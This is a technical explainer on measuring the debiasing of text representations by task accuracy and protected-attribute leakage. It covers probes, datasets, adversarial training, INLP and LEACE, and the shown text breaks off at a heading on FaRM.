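# Measuring the debiasing of language model representations by task accuracy and leakage of protected attributes

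## What is measured, and why does it take two scores?

A text encoder is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns a piece of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's representation. Other programs then use the vector instead of the words. For example, a classifier trained on such vectors can sort tweets by sentiment or biographies by profession. Representations often also encode information the task doesn't need, such as the gender, race or age of the person who wrote the text or whom it describes. Debiasing methods try to remove that information. Researchers mostly judge such a method by two scores, one for how well the vectors still work for the task and one for how much they still reveal about the person.

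The two scores are easiest to explain with a task from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. Each text is a short online biography whose first sentence names the person's profession. The researchers removed that sentence and trained a classifier to predict the profession from the rest. In their invented example, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes, and the correct answer is "nurse". Predicting the profession is the main task, and the first score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Gender is the protected attribute, a personal trait that the representation should not reveal. A recruiter needs to know about the nurse's experience but doesn't need to know the nurse's gender.

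The second score comes from a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the protected attribute from the finished representations, with the encoder frozen. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) call the probe an attacker in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They define an attribute as leaked if a classifier can predict it from the representation with above-chance accuracy, and as guarded if nobody can train such a classifier. The leakage score is the probe's accuracy compared with chance.

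Chance level is the score of always guessing the most common group. With equal numbers of women and men it is 50%, so a probe with 52% accuracy has detected almost no gender information. With five groups of equal size it is 20%, and 52% would be a serious leak. Unequal groups make accuracy alone hard to interpret. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), classifiers predict the gender of Stack Overflow users from their self-descriptions with 74.2% accuracy when the vectors come from BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, and 74.1% when they come from the much larger Llama 3.1. That would be a large leak if half of those users were men, but no leak if three quarters were. Researchers avoid this problem by balancing the groups or by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group, as Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues do in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream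 Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024). With two groups, always guessing the same one then scores 50% whatever their sizes.

Either score alone is easy to satisfy. Suppose an encoder mapped every biography to the same all-zero vector. No probe could beat chance, so the encoder would have a perfect leakage score and would rank first if leakage were the only measure. But the profession classifier could do no better than predict "professor" every time. It would be right about 30% of the time, since professors account for 118,400 of the 397,340 biographies.

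An encoder without debiasing fails in the opposite way, by doing well on the task but leaking the attribute. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) found that BERT without debiasing reached 79.9% accuracy on the 28 professions, while a probe recovered gender with 99.3% accuracy. When BERT was trained further on the profession task (fine-tuned), task accuracy rose to 85.2% and leakage was 98.5%. The fine-tuned encoder is better on task accuracy, but the probe can still recover almost everyone's gender from it. Leakage also occurs when the attribute doesn't help with the task. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data constructed so that race and sentiment were unrelated, and a probe still recovered race with 64.5% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%.

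### Gender without gendered words

Classifiers can still predict a person's gender from a text after the words that state it are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 professions, and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining words. A simple classifier based on which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. The network relied most on words like "women", "husband" and "mother". So many words correlate with gender that deleting all of them was not feasible.

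In biographies, some of this may reflect real differences in what men and women do within a profession. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, ruled that out by design. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. Large language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 pairs, so every profile appeared under every name with identical qualifications. The researchers removed names and contact details and neutralised gendered nouns, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater* and replacing *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) with a single joint form. They turned the remaining text into weighted word counts, a much simpler representation than a neural encoder's, and trained a linear classifier to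 predict the gender of the deleted name.

The classifier averaged 82.5% on résumés written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% on those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% on those by Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model, where chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from a few harmless-looking words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often in résumés for women. In résumés for men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the clean-up had already merged into one form, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. Nothing in the profiles called for the difference, so the language models must have introduced it in response to the name.

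Ethnicity hardly leaked, with accuracies between 50.0% and 52.1% for the same three models. This is probably largely because the name was the only hint of ethnicity in the design. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested de-identified résumés whose prose contained cultural cues of graded strength, and language models recovered the demographic group at an overall rate of 0.757. Every model succeeded every time with the strongest cues, but the rate with the faintest cues ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 depending on the model.

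### Two reasons to want low leakage

Recoverable gender is a precondition for one kind of discriminatory hiring, which is the usual reason for wanting leakage low, but Leininger and colleagues note that it is not evidence of such hiring. Elazar and Goldberg want software that rates credit, prices insurance or helps choose job applicants to make decisions that don't depend on race or gender. Leaving the attribute out of the input fields is not enough, because other features predict it. Removing it from the representation would be enough, since a classifier that works only from the vector cannot depend on information the vector does not contain. But a profession classifier may make no use of gender even when the vector contains it, so how far lower leakage makes actual decisions fairer is an empirical question.

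The other reason is privacy, which matters even when nobody uses the vectors to make decisions. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a language model that summarises hospital stays. A hospital may restrict access to clinical notes but let the vectors computed from them pass into a search index, log or monitoring system, where people with no right to read the notes can access them. The researchers trained probes to predict a patient's recorded race from such vectors, using five groups of equal size, so chance accuracy was 20%. They also adapted the model to hide race in one vector, its internal state at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probe's accuracy on that vector fell close to chance, but race remained much easier to recover from the average of the states over all the prompt's tokens. A hospital that tested only the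 last-token vector but exported the average would therefore give patients little protection.

Privacy is a more demanding reason for debiasing than fairness, because it depends on what anyone could extract from the vector with any tool, not only on what the classifier uses. Even when leakage of one attribute is low, everything else in the vector remains exposed. Erasing gender does little for a person's privacy if a stranger can still recover their medical question. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed source texts from the output of commercial encoders. For health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters, encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

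### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

Papers on this subject use the word "extrinsic" in two nearly opposite senses. One comes from research on what neural networks encode. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes extrinsic probing as testing whether a property can be predicted from a representation, and intrinsic probing as also finding out how the property is encoded, such as in which dimensions of the vector. Leakage is an extrinsic measure in this sense, because a separate probe is applied to the finished representation and its score doesn't show where in the vector the attribute is encoded.

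Bias researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic metrics differently. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, call a metric extrinsic if it measures bias in how a model performs a task, such as predicting professions, and intrinsic if it measures the representation itself. By this definition, a gender probe is intrinsic. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, also call leakage intrinsic, as do Iskander and colleagues. All of them reserve "extrinsic" for gaps in the model's decisions, above all the true positive rate (TPR) gap. The TPR is the share of a class's members that the model identifies correctly, and the gap is the difference in that rate between groups. For example, one of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers recognised 71% of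 the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. A claim that a method reduces "extrinsic" bias may therefore refer to a probe's results or to gaps in the model's decisions, and the reader has to check the formula to find out which.

### The datasets and where their labels come from

Three datasets recur throughout this literature. Their makers inferred people's race, age or gender from other information instead of asking them, so a probe's accuracy measures only how well it predicts the inferred labels.

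The dialect tweets, known as DIAL, involve the loosest inference. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by users in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged the racial make-up of these areas for each user. A statistical model then combined the neighbourhood figures with the words of the tweets, so a message from a largely black neighbourhood could still be classed as something other than African-American English because of its vocabulary. They call the neighbourhood figure a rough proxy for the author's demographics, and warn that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American.

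Elazar and Goldberg turned this corpus into a test of debiasing. They kept the tweets that the model labeled with more than 80% confidence, and used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for black and white authors. The main task was to predict sentiment, which they labeled from the emojis in each tweet before deleting them. A tweet's words helped determine its race label, so they also predict that label unusually well, and Elazar and Goldberg therefore describe the data as an extreme case. An encoder and classifier trained directly to predict race reached 83.9% accuracy. Because race is inferred from dialect here, a probe mainly recovers a way of writing.

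The same tweets are also called Moji. Shen and colleagues train on 100,000 of them, represented as vectors from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis. They deliberately skew the training set so that 40% of the tweets are happy and in African-American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the two remaining combinations make up 10% each. Dialect therefore predicts sentiment in the training set, but not in the balanced test set. In Elazar and Goldberg's main version, dialect and sentiment are unrelated throughout, so leakage figures from the two versions are not comparable.

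PAN16 comes from a 2016 competition in predicting authors' traits. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* that annotators searched for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account. The annotators took each user's age from a published birth date or, more often, estimated it from the year the user started a degree. They judged gender from the user's photograph and name, and dropped unclear cases. The age estimate would put someone who started university at forty in the wrong age band, and people without a degree or a LinkedIn page are mostly missing. The English training set covers only 428 users, six of them aged 65 or over, with up to 1,000 tweets each. With so few users, a probe may partly learn to recognise individuals unless each user's tweets are kept together in either the training or the test data. The main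 task in debiasing work is to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the mention itself removed. For age, Elazar and Goldberg merge the five bands into two, which makes chance accuracy 50%, while Masoudian and colleagues keep all five, which makes it 20%.

Bias in Bios, the source of the running example, takes its biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 professions. They took the gender labels from the pronouns. People usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so the subjects probably chose the pronouns themselves, though the researchers could not be sure who had written each text. The researchers also acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it.

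When the gender label is drawn from pronouns, the text also contains the answer unless someone deletes them. Masoudian and colleagues removed explicit gender words before training BERT on the professions, and measured a leakage of 67.0% at 84.3% accuracy. Iskander and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT leaked 98.5% at nearly the same accuracy. The two teams trained BERT and scored their probes differently, but the removal of gender words presumably accounts for most of the 31-point difference. Neither team had yet applied any debiasing method to the vectors.

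## How are the two scores produced?

The standard procedure for producing the two scores comes from Elazar and Goldberg. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, worked out nearly the same procedure independently. For the sentiment task, Elazar and Goldberg went through five steps:

1. They trained an encoder and a task classifier together to predict the sentiment of 166,000 tweets. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running state, here of 300 numbers. The state after the last word is the representation. The classifier was a small network with one hidden layer, and its accuracy on 10,000 held-out tweets is the first score.
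2. They froze the encoder, so that nothing in the later steps could change it.
3. They ran all the tweets through the encoder and kept the resulting vectors, together with the race label of each tweet.
4. They trained a new probe, starting from random weights, to predict race from the vectors of the 166,000 training tweets. The probe had no access to the encoder or to the words.
5. They measured the probe's accuracy on the vectors of the 10,000 held-out tweets, which is the second score.

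Both labels were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50% for sentiment and for race. To test a debiasing method that works during training, researchers change only step 1 and compare the two scores with those of the ordinary encoder.

The ordinary encoders leaked in every setting. The sentiment encoder reached 67.4% accuracy with 64.5% race leakage. Elazar and Goldberg read through the errors behind this seemingly low accuracy and found many tweets that a person could also get wrong, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy." An encoder trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user reached 81.2% accuracy and leaked race at 71.5%. On the PAN16 data, the mention encoders leaked gender at 60.1% and age at 59.4%. DeepMoji, a ready-made emoji encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets, leaked even more. A probe recovered race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better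 than the 83.9% of a network trained only to predict race.

### Adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg built this procedure to test adversarial training, which adds a third network to step 1. This network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the technique in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to make image classifiers trained on one collection of pictures, such as synthetic ones, work on another. They trained an encoder whose vectors did not reveal which collection a picture came from. In debiasing, the adversary predicts the race or gender of a text's author instead of the collection.

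Each network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when its predictions are bad. The loss here is cross-entropy. If a network gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −ln p, which is 0.69 for an even guess between two groups and 0.11 for a correct answer given with 90% confidence. The three networks have two different goals:

- The adversary minimises L(adversary), its own loss in predicting race.
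- The encoder and the task classifier minimise L(task) − λ · L(adversary).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's total loss falls as the adversary's loss rises. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much task performance training will trade for that reduction. For example, one invented encoder has a task loss of 0.60 and an adversary loss of 0.50, so the adversary can still partly predict race. Another has a task loss of 0.65 and an adversary loss of 0.69, so the adversary does no better than chance. With λ at 1, the total losses are 0.10 and −0.04, so training favours the second encoder. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.50 and 0.51, so training favours the first.

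Two networks with opposed goals would normally need alternating training runs. Ganin and Lempitsky avoided this with a gradient-reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. Neural networks learn in two passes. In the forward pass, the input flows through the network and produces a prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works out for every weight how a small change would affect the loss (the gradient) and adjusts the weight accordingly. The gradient-reversal layer leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary above the layer therefore improves as usual, while the encoder below it receives the opposite instruction. In one step, each encoder weight θ changes as follows, where μ is the step size:

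θ ← θ − μ · (∂L(task)/∂θ − λ · ∂L(adversary)/∂θ)

The first term moves the encoder towards better sentiment predictions, and the second moves it away from whatever currently helps the adversary. The rest of the training is standard, so the method is easy to add to almost any network.

### Why the adversary's accuracy is not a leakage score

The adversary already predicts race from the representation, and *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) used the accuracy of such an adversary as the leakage score. The paper trained encoders to predict the ratings of online reviews while hiding the reviewer's age, sex and location. An adversary recovered the location with 53.4% accuracy when the encoder was not trained to resist it and with 22.1% when it was, against a chance level of 20.0%. For sex the figures were 66.9% and 62.9%, against 62.3%. The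 paper concluded that the representations hid much of the reviewers' personal information. Coavoux and colleagues and Elazar and Goldberg both criticised it for not training a fresh probe to check this.

In Elazar and Goldberg's training runs, the adversary's accuracy on held-out tweets dropped to around 50% early on and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its vectors. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets, but it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

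The probe trains on fixed vectors, while the adversary trains on vectors that the encoder changes at every step to make the adversary's current weights fail. Suppose one number in the vector is positive for African-American English and negative for Standard American English. Once the adversary learns to use the sign, the encoder can make it fail by swapping the signs. This removes no information, but the adversary then has to learn the opposite rule. Its accuracy could stay around 50% throughout training even though a fresh probe would find the sign immediately. Ganin and Lempitsky had already pointed out that the adversary's loss measures how different two groups of vectors are only if the adversary is trained optimally, and during training it usually isn't.

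Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the leakage was due to overfitting, meaning that the encoder and adversary had completely removed the protected attribute from the training tweets' vectors but failed to generalise to held-out tweets. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets' vectors and tested them on the other 10%. If overfitting were the cause, the probes should have scored about 50%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute, so the information remained even in the tweets on which the adversary had trained.

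Later work mostly uses separate classifiers for training and evaluation. For instance, *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) inserts a network between the encoder and the classifier to remove demographic information from the vectors. It trains this network against a discriminator and uses a separate probing network for evaluation.

### What adversarial training removed

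The table gives the scores for all four combinations of task and attribute. Every leakage figure comes from a fresh probe, and chance level is 50% throughout.

| Main task, attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
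| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Leakage is easier to compare after subtracting chance level. In the sentiment case, adversarial training reduced leakage from 64.5% to 56.0%, or from 14.5 to 6.0 points above chance. That is a reduction of about 59%, compared with 13% without the subtraction. The same correction makes the drop in task accuracy look larger. Sentiment accuracy also has a chance level of 50%, so the 2.7-point drop is about 16% of the 17.4 points by which the encoder had exceeded chance.

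Leakage fell less in the other combinations. For race in the mention task, leakage above chance fell from 21.5 points to 13.1, a reduction of 39%. The reduction was 22% for age and only 16% for gender. Mention accuracy on the dialect tweets rose by 0.3 points, or about 30 tweets out of 10,000, but each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy did not change than that it improved. The 6.0 points of race leakage that remained in the sentiment encoder are far too many to be sampling error.

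Elazar and Goldberg considered this a hard test for the probe, because it had to learn from the same vectors used in the adversarial training. They repeated the sentiment test with 166,000 more tweets that had not been used in that training, and the probe reached 59.7%. The 59% reduction is therefore probably too favourable an estimate for new text, although there is no matching figure for the ordinary encoder on the new tweets. *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, later re-examined the mention experiments and found that the probe generalised poorly to new samples.

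Some of the remaining leakage came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained the debiased sentiment encoder ten times from different random starting weights, trained a probe on each, and looked for tweets for which at least nine of the ten probes predicted the race label correctly, such as "Naw im cool" and "I want to be tan again". Words in the consistently classified tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the adversary has few chances to remove race information from the word's vector.

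Elazar and Goldberg swapped the word vectors of an ordinary encoder and a debiased one. Leakage was 59.3% with the debiased LSTM and ordinary word vectors, and 67.8% with the ordinary LSTM and debiased word vectors. Most of the leakage therefore came from the LSTM, which combines the word vectors into a representation of the whole tweet and is harder to inspect than a list of words.

### When race predicts sentiment

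In the balanced tweets, race and sentiment were unrelated, which is rare in real data. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of CVs sorted into managerial and non-managerial, where women may be underrepresented in the managerial class because of existing bias. They simulated this kind of correlation by splitting the groups 80/20 within each task class while keeping each label balanced overall. In the gender version, for example, men would write 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones.

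Ordinary encoders trained on such data leaked more. In the sentiment task, race leakage rose from 64.5% to 73.5% and task accuracy from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because picking up dialect now helps an encoder predict sentiment. In the mention task, race leakage rose only from 71.5% to 73.8%. On PAN16, the change in leakage was 3.9 points for gender and 0.3 for age.

The probe in these experiments was trained and scored on balanced data, even though the encoder's training data was skewed. On the skewed tweets, a probe could predict race with 80% accuracy from a vector that encoded sentiment perfectly and nothing else, by predicting the race that usually goes with each sentiment. That score would suggest a serious leak, even though the vector held no separate information about race. On balanced tweets, the same method would be right 50% of the time, so a probe that beats chance must be using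 information about race beyond what sentiment implies.

Adversarial training had about the same effect here as on balanced data. One adversary cut race leakage by 55%, from 23.5 to 10.6 points above chance, and task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. But the remaining leakage was much higher than the 6.0 points on balanced data.

### Stronger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways of strengthening the adversary so that a fresh probe would not outperform it. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. They gave these adversaries different random starting weights, hoping that each would target a different trace of the attribute. The probe had 300 hidden units throughout. The table shows selected results on balanced data, with task accuracy followed by the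 distance of the probe's accuracy from 50%.

| Adversary | Sentiment / race | Mention / gender | Mention / age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4 / 14.5 | 77.5 / 10.1 | 74.7 / 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 64.7 / 6.0 | 75.6 / 8.5 | 72.5 / 7.3 |
| 500 units | 64.1 / 6.7 | 73.8 / 8.1 | 71.4 / 4.3 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 / 7.1 | 75.7 / 5.4 | 71.9 / 9.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 64.9 / 7.4 | 75.6 / 4.9 | 72.5 / 6.8 |
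| λ = 3 | 65.8 / 10.2 | 73.7 / 6.4 | 72.5 / 6.3 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 / – | 73.6 / 6.5 | 69.0 / 3.2 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 / 4.8 | 74.3 / 4.1 | 70.1 / 5.7 |

No setting was best for all three attributes, and none brought leakage to zero. Using five adversaries left the least leakage for race, with a probe accuracy of 54.8%, and for gender. For age, leakage was lowest with λ at 5, but task accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The same λ reduced the sentiment encoder's accuracy to chance. An adversary with 8,000 units left slightly more age leakage than no adversary. On the unbalanced tweets, larger adversaries and most other values of λ left considerably more leakage than the default. Only the five adversaries improved on it, with 8.6 points of leakage and 71.5% task accuracy.

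The probe for age at λ = 3 scored 43.7%, below chance. Elazar and Goldberg count that as a leak of 6.3 points, since reversing its answers would make them right 56.3% of the time.

Stronger adversarial training was also unstable. With five adversaries, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. Four other changes didn't help either: restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding layers to it, and randomly switching off parts of the vectors during training.

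One weakness of using several adversaries is that they tend to learn the same thing, because they have the same architecture and the same data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty to counter this. Each adversary turns the representation into its own hidden vector, and the penalty grows with the overlap between the hidden vectors of any two adversaries. The penalty is zero when the vectors are orthogonal, so it pushes the adversaries to detect race in different ways.

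Han and colleagues used the skewed Moji version of the sentiment task and trained two more layers on top of the fixed DeepMoji vectors. They ran every method ten times. Accuracy was 71.6% without an adversary, 74.3% with one, 74.1% with three ordinary adversaries and 74.5% with three diverse ones. The diverse adversaries also made training more stable, reducing the standard deviation of accuracy across runs from 0.99 points to 0.28.

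The adversaries hardly reduced leakage from the last hidden layer, though. A linear probe on that layer recovered race with 85.6% accuracy without an adversary and 84.5% with the three diverse ones. Measured above chance, leakage fell by only about 3%, from 35.6 points to 34.5. Projecting the attribute out of finished vectors reduced the probe's accuracy to 66.6%, but also lowered task accuracy. The adversaries had more effect on the classifier's output, the scores it uses to decide between happy and sad. Race leakage from those scores fell from 70.1% to 61.1%, and the TPR gap between the two dialect groups fell from 31.8 points to 8.4. In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe leakage as close to its lower bound, which doesn't fit these numbers. They conclude more accurately in the results section that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy. They attribute this partly to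 the fixed DeepMoji encoder, which the adversaries could not change.

Liu and colleagues met the same difficulties with a current language model when they used a gradient-reversal layer to hide patients' race while adapting Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays. A linear probe on the last-token vector scored 23.0% after ordinary training and 20.3% after 1,200 steps with λ at 0.02, where chance was 20%. When the same run continued to 2,000 steps, the score rose back to 22.7%. With λ raised to 0.5, leakage after 2,000 steps was 22.8%, and the summaries' ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference texts, was 7.2 instead of 14.9. A larger λ therefore reduces utility without reliably reducing leakage, and the result depends on when training stops.

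### What a report of leakage has to state

A report has to state the chance level, which can differ even between versions of the same test. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses Elazar and Goldberg's tasks and reports that a probe recovers race from debiased sentiment vectors with 64.1% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg measured nearly the same accuracy, 64.5%, before debiasing, but in the 2026 version 64.1% is within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the more common group. Because of the 80/20 problem, reports should also give the balance of the attribute within each task class, in both the probe's training and test data.

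A reader also needs to know which texts were used to train the encoder, train the probe and compute the score, and whether texts by or about the same person could appear in more than one split. Liu and colleagues kept all of a patient's records in the same split. Elazar and Goldberg's scores come from their development set, the held-out data researchers use to choose settings. If someone tries a dozen adversaries and reports the one with the lowest leakage on that set, part of its advantage may be luck. Liu and colleagues instead chose their stopping point on one set of patients and measured leakage on another.

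Papers should also report the type of probe, since a weak probe makes any method look good. Coavoux and colleagues warned that one probe's failure is not sufficient evidence that a representation is safe. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a study of voice recordings, found that stronger adversarial training lowered the accuracy of linear probes for gender and accent, but nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports results from a five-layer network, the strongest probe in its search, and repeats the test with three other kinds of classifier.

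Researchers should report how many times they trained the encoder and the probe, and how much the scores varied. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders to find the persistent tweets but gave no spread for their leakage scores, so small differences between their adversaries are hard to interpret. Han and colleagues gave standard deviations over ten runs. Liu and colleagues gave 95% intervals, which cover the uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not from retraining. Their best result was 20.3% (18.8% to 21.9%), compared with 23.0% (21.4% to 24.7%) without debiasing. Only the first interval includes chance, but the two overlap slightly, even with 2,500 test cases.

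## How do debiasing methods remove an attribute, and what do they score?

Adversarial training changes the encoder, so it requires access to the encoder's weights. Erasure instead changes the vectors the encoder produces. A researcher uses vectors with attribute labels to fit a function that removes the attribute, then applies that function to every vector from then on. This takes much less compute than retraining a large language model. The earliest methods removed only the information a linear classifier could use, while later ones are meant to remove what a neural network could use as well.

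### INLP

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction w, and only a vector's position along that direction affects the prediction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used this fact in *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To remove gender, INLP goes through three steps:

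1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract from each vector x its component along w, so that x becomes x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance.

An invented example shows why one round may not be enough. It has four biographies, each represented by a vector of two numbers. The second number is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The first number minus the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. The last column is for LEACE, the next method.

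| Biography | Original | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, surgeon | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Man, surgeon | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, nurse | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, nurse | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The first classifier finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the women from the men perfectly. After INLP removes it, the women's average is (0.5, 0.5) and the men's is (−0.5, −0.5), so some gender information remains. A rule that labels everything above 1 as a woman still labels three of the four vectors correctly. A second round removes the direction (1, 1), which turns all four vectors into (0, 0) and so removes the information about profession too.

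Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so INLP can run for many rounds before it does this much damage. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) tested it on Bias in Bios with a nonlinear probe, where chance for gender was 53.9%. With BERT's vectors, profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.8% and gender leakage from 99.6% to 94.9%, a reduction of only about 10% in leakage above chance. With FastText, an older encoder whose word vectors were summed, profession accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.3% and leakage from 98.9% to 67.4%, a 70% reduction above chance. Task accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, but INLP removed far more gender information from FastText, presumably because less of it was in a form that only a nonlinear probe can use.

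### LEACE and linear guardedness

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a single formula. It is designed to make representations linearly guarded. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation as linearly guarded if, under any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if averaging several scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex.

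For an attribute with two values, linear guardedness holds exactly when both groups have the same mean vector. If they do, any linear predictor gives both groups the same mean score. Because the loss is convex, guessing that mean score for everyone gives an expected loss no higher than the predictor's in either group, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. If the mean vectors differ, some linear score is higher on average for one group, and a predictor can use the difference to reduce its loss.

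LEACE makes the means equal with the following formula:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

μ is the mean of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The formula first subtracts the mean, then multiplies by Σ^(−1/2) to rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In this rescaled space, P keeps only the component along the line between the two group means. Σ^(1/2) converts that component back to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from x. If Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead. For a two-valued attribute, LEACE removes at most one dimension.

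In the example, μ is (0, 0) and Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula then replaces each vector (x₁, x₂) with (x₂, x₂). The vectors for women and men now have the same mean, and they still encode the profession. Setting the first number to zero would also have equalised the means, but the squared changes to the four vectors would have totalled 8 instead of 4. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any linear function that achieves linear guardedness. However, a small change to the vectors does not guarantee a small loss on the main task. A variant called SPLINCE therefore also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, and a variant by He and colleagues equalises the group means separately within each task class.

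The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the formula. On that data, a fully trained linear probe gives every text the same score, so a chance-level result is guaranteed and provides no evidence about new texts. The group means of new texts will differ slightly, and only a test on held-out data can show how much a linear probe gains from that difference.

### From linear to nonlinear guardedness

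A nonlinear probe can still recover gender when women's and men's vectors have the same mean. Suppose the women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave these vectors as they are. But the product of the two numbers in each vector is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn that rule.

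The same vectors show that linear guardedness limits how low a predictor's loss can go, not how accurate it can be. The linear rule "a woman if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is right for three of the four. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy wouldn't find this rule, because it minimises its loss by giving everyone a 50% probability.

Nonlinear guardedness means that no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover the attribute. It requires the vectors to be statistically independent of the attribute, so women's and men's vectors must have the same distribution, not only the same mean. One approach is to compute many nonlinear features of each vector and apply linear erasure to those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects against linear predictors that use those features, but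 not against a probe that combines them nonlinearly.

### FaRM

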